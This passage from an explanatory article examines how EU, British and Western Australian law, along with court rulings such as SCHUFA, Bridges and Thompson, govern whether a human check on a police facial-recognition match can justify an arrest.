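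Even where the rule applies, it may not achieve much. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, allow the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers and suggest that recording both checks in the system's logs may be enough. The Act doesn't require the second reviewer to be unaware of the first one's answer. In face-matching experiments by Howard and colleagues, a verdict from another person swayed people about as much as one from a computer. Having two people compare the same two photographs also doesn't produce any evidence that Marsh was at the store.

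### What applies already

All of Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 are among the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the AI Act doesn't require two people to verify a face match, and it doesn't bar police from arresting someone solely because of a search of stored images. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply.

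An earlier law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, partly fills the gap. It governs how police in the EU handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the software is AI, if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can make exceptions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. But if a human intervenes only after the decision, Marsh has already spent a night in a cell.

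### Ten seconds and a click

Suppose software sends a detective unit 100 face matches in a year, 10 of which show the wrong person. For each match, an officer looks at the two photographs for about ten seconds and clicks "confirmed". Police then arrest all 100 people. Because the officer confirmed every match, on a literal reading no arrest was based solely on the software. Yet police would have arrested the same 10 innocent people without the officer's review.

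A second officer gets the same 100 matches but finds out where each person was at the time of the crime. She drops eight of the innocent people and, by mistake, three of the guilty ones. Her checks change the result, mostly for the better. A judge who asked only whether a human was involved would have to treat the two officers alike.

The first officer's check would not count under European regulators' guidelines on the EU's general data protection law, which uses the same word. The regulators wrote that an organisation can't escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. For the drill theft, these would presumably include the other candidates and the quality of the still as well as the photograph of Marsh.

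The EU's Court of Justice decided the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a match report could count as the decision if detectives nearly always arrest the person it names. *SCHUFA* didn't involve the police, though, so a court would still have to extend the ruling to them.

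These answers are good but hard to enforce in a single case. The first officer was right 90 times, and a careful reviewer would have confirmed those matches too, so a confirmation doesn't show whether the officer reviewed the match carefully. Marsh's lawyer would need records of what the officer looked at, for how long, and how often he had rejected a match. Even a meaningful review might involve only looking longer at the same two faces.

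### British law on automated decisions

Britain has put part of the regulators' approach into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a police decision is based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. So an officer's clicks wouldn't automatically count as meaningful involvement.

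But Parliament didn't define "meaningful" any further, and it let ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. A future home secretary could use this power to require a proper investigation or to declare a brief look enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has advised organisations that reviewers should interpret a system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to reject the recommendation.

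The Act also relaxed the old law, which had banned most significant decisions of this kind unless another law allowed them. Police may now take such decisions more freely if they provide safeguards, but the restriction still applies to sensitive data such as face templates. They can withhold some safeguards for reasons such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

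For arrests, older law may protect people better. A constable needs reasonable grounds for suspicion. In *O'Hara* (1997), the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion, so an order from a superior isn't enough. But the officer can rely on what other people have said, and no British court seems to have decided how much a face match adds to those grounds.

### From *Bridges* to Shaun Thompson

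The main British rulings are about where police use live facial recognition cameras and whom they look for. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after the cameras scanned crowds he was in, once in Cardiff city centre and once at a protest. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its policy left officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where they used the cameras. The court didn't ban the technology, and it found the interference with Bridges's privacy proportionate.

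The court also found that the force hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that officers always looked at a match before acting on it, but the judges didn't accept this as an answer because people also misidentify faces. No other European ruling comes as close to finding that a human check can't make up for an untested tool.

Shaun Thompson's case against the Met, brought with Big Brother Watch director Silkie Carlo, tested whether a newer policy had fixed the problem. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) recorded that officers had rightly doubted whether Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but had continued the stop, questioning him and making him prove his identity. Thompson said in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that his bank cards and passport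 hadn't convinced them.

The court never ruled on whether that stop was lawful, because Thompson had withdrawn that part of his claim in a settlement under which the Met paid him. The Met had also rewritten its policy after he sued. According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, the Met removed broad watchlist categories such as victims and associates of wanted people.

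The claimants' remaining argument was that the new policy still gave officers too much freedom. They used analysis by Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, to argue that police could in practice choose almost any busy area of the city. On 21 April 2026, the High Court disagreed, finding that the policy had clear enough criteria to stop officers acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. Thompson said he would appeal.

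The claimants had accepted that the Met has the power to use live facial recognition, and they didn't argue that its use was disproportionate. The court also heard no developed argument about discrimination, and left open whether a properly evidenced claim could succeed. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including how much an officer must do to verify an alert before detaining someone. The Met therefore can't fairly cite the judgment as approval of its checks.

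### The plan for a new British law

The UK government accepts that the present law is confusing. Its consultation on a new law drew 13,845 submissions, and many respondents wanted police to use the technology only when less intrusive methods wouldn't work, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The government published its response on 4 November 2026.

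The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a law that would let police use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and they have intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the tools for bias. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, but only in extreme cases. Ministers would consult the watchdog on a code of practice.

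An injunction would be a much stronger sanction than most American police departments face. But the announcement includes no rule on what an officer must check before acting on a match, though the code of practice could supply one. The announcement's only reference to a human decision is in a supportive quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who looks forward to "a real police officer making the final decision".

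William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked what "meaningful oversight" would involve in practice, which safeguards would be in the law and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Big Brother Watch objected that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached" and called for a halt to the expansion until safeguards exist. The ICO supports more specific legislation but warned that a second regulator could contradict the ICO's decisions, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*.

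By 17 November, the government hadn't put the necessary Police Reform Bill before Parliament. It is already paying £11 million to triple the number of live recognition vans available to forces. It also plans to use live recognition for immigration enforcement, including against people who have overstayed a visa, which can be a civil rather than a criminal matter. The Home Office said Webster's office would help oversee this. Webster told reporters that nobody had consulted him and that this oversight was outside his remit.

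In 2023, the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing, which commits British forces to AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The covenant may help a chief constable refuse a bad product, but it isn't legislation, and Marsh couldn't sue a force just for breaking it.

### Western Australia's rule

Eurasia Review reports that under the Western Australian police's published policy, a live alert alone gives an officer no grounds to arrest anyone or to exercise any other police power. An officer who gets an alert for Marsh can walk up to him and ask his name, but can't handcuff or search him just because the system flagged him.

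This rule is clearer than the European test because it limits what the alert can justify, whereas the European test depends on whether a human took part. Under this rule, the officers who stopped Thompson in London would have needed grounds other than the alert before threatening to arrest him. If Marsh is already wanted on a warrant, the officer only has to confirm who he is, since the warrant supplies the grounds for the arrest.

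The rule would be much weaker if an officer could satisfy it by saying, "I looked at the two pictures and I agreed with the system." That is more than an alert alone, but it adds very little. A better policy would state that the officer's agreement with the software doesn't count as a separate ground. The rule is also only the force's own policy, so the police can change it without Parliament's approval.

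### The INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit

Countries without any of these rules can use the *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*, the main international guidance on the ethics of police AI. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, published it in 2023 with EU funding. Its five core principles are lawfulness, minimising harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Human autonomy includes human control and oversight.

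The toolkit's most useful parts are probably the practical ones, which include questionnaires that help a police force assess whether it is ready to adopt AI and what could go wrong with a particular system. A small force could use them before buying a face search tool, when it is still easy to decide against it. But the toolkit is voluntary, and a force that wants a product fills in the questionnaires itself. The toolkit also doesn't set a standard of evidence for an arrest, because that depends on national law.

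### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have penalised a police force under Article 5 of the AI Act, and no European or British court appears to have ruled an arrest unlawful because the decision was solely automated. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each EU country decides whether to fine its own public authorities. Regulators can't enforce the duties in Articles 14 and 26 until those duties apply.

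The approval process may have begun to operate. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, an article on the Czech legal site Dostupný advokát, describes a first decision on whether to authorise biometric identification. The authority considered whether the technology worked and other factors, including whether the place was open to the public. The article reports one authorisation and no penalty.

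Regulators have done more with ordinary data protection law. In February 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor after officers used Clearview AI unlawfully. Biometric Update reported that a recent ICO review found British forces need to improve their oversight, including by checking for accuracy and bias and making sure they are allowed to use the pictures in their databases. Neither the fine nor the review concerned an officer who approved a match without checking it.

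The annual reports required by Article 5 should eventually show how often European police asked to use live recognition and how often judges refused. Article 5 doesn't require the reports to include how many people the system wrongly flagged, or how many of those mistakes an officer caught before stopping anyone.
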